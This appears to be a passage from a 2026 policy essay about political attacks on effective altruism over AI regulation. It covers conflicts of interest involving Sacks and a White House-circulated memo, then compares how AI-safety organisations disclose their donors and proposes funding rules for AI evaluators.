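Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that Sacks widened his accusations to include a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups linked to effective altruism that were pushing for tougher regulation. This is partly accurate about funding, because a few donors support many of the groups. But Sacks had a conflict of his own. The New York Times reported in 2025 that he had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while advising the president on AI. He replied that he had sold many holdings at considerable cost, and the White House had given him ethics waivers. The Week's *AI* reports that he lost the post in March 2026.

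The attacks intensified after the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post in which Trump, without naming anyone, called people who warn about AI "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and predicted that they would turn out to be working for people hostile to American interests. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

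That September a memo on effective altruism began circulating inside the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, although Agence France-Presse called it a White House memo. The memo said effective altruism had built an "AI-doom pipeline" and accused it of valuing "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". It named Amodei as one of the network's creators and called his family's links to the network "The Anthropic knot".

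Some of these links are real, though Anthropic plays them down. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the term effective altruism, and her brother has denied being a member of the movement. People can reject the label and still share friends, relatives and early investors with it. But shared connections don't show that anyone gave or followed instructions. The memo's complaints about veganism and shrimp are irrelevant to whether an AI model needs testing.

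The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired effective altruism, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that the movement aims to save lives, reduce suffering and prevent catastrophes. He cited a GiveWell estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that global health has long received much more of the movement's money than AI. Both men answer the charge that effective altruists are a doomsday cult, but neither addresses how much influence a few donors have over AI policy.

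The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Critics of the administration told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that the administration was attacking an unpopular movement to distract people from that concern.

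Trump's supporters are also divided. More than 60 of them, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First asking him to examine and approve powerful models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reported that effective altruists had a role in the group's origins, which made some Trump allies suspect an "astroturf" campaign, one that wealthy interests disguise as a popular movement. Bannon had opposed the technology companies' agenda before, so his support was probably sincere. Readers could still have judged the letter better if they had known who started and funded the group.

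### Comparing disclosure rules

Donor-funded groups differ widely in what they reveal, and so do industry-funded ones.

| Organisation | What the public can see | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Donors of $70,000 or more, with amounts and dates | Smaller gifts |
| METR | Many donors' names, and a ban on AI company money | Amounts, and donors missing from the list |
| Tarbell Center | Names of donors above $10,000 | Which donor paid for which fellow, unless the newsroom discloses it |
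| Public First Action | Gifts that donors or the group announce, such as Anthropic's | Most other donors |
| Leading the Future | Super PAC donors and amounts, by law | Any donors to its 501(c)(4) group |

Epoch AI's *Funders* page is the best model of disclosure here. It lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026, about a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient announced, so readers can check one record against the other. Tarbell's funding is harder to check. Coefficient's public archive lists $3.7 million in direct grants to the centre, while Manifund's database attributes about $23 million to Coefficient. The two may count different kinds of grant, but readers cannot tell which figure to use.

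In 2024, Epoch used money from OpenAI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding until OpenAI announced an impressive score on FrontierMath that December. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. The score may have been fair, but people had good reason to doubt it. Epoch later admitted that it should have been more open.

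One standard could cover all these organisations, from a Google-funded trade association to a charity that Tallinn's fund supports. Any group that tests AI models, lobbies on AI laws or testifies about them could publish its large donors, the amounts they gave, and any significant shares they hold in AI companies. Funders with such shares could agree not to choose which company an evaluator examines or see the evaluator's findings early. Small donors could remain anonymous, which would protect people who fear retaliation from an employer or the government, a reasonable fear after OpenAI's subpoenas and the president's posts.

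Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. A foundation that holds Anthropic shares could remove one by selling them, which is easier now that they trade publicly. The sale would also protect its grantees from a fall in AI stocks. Wei, Ezell and colleagues recommended more independent sources of funding for AI policy work. AI companies could, for example, pay a fee to a regulator, which would hire the evaluators. American national banks already pay for their federal examiners this way. Companies could still lobby the regulator, but neither they nor a donor could stop paying an evaluator whose findings they disliked. Congress would have to pass a law to set up the fee.

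Anthropic's co-founders may soon have far more to give than Moskovitz does, which would test the existing rules. METR could not accept their money while they work at Anthropic, even through a donor-advised fund, because its ban covers gifts made at an employee's direction. It is less clear whether METR could accept the money if a co-founder left the company, or gave $10 billion to a new foundation whose staff chose the grants. If that gift were in Anthropic stock, the foundation would have a conflict about as large as the one Bass described, and METR would need to decide whether the foundation's money counts as independent.
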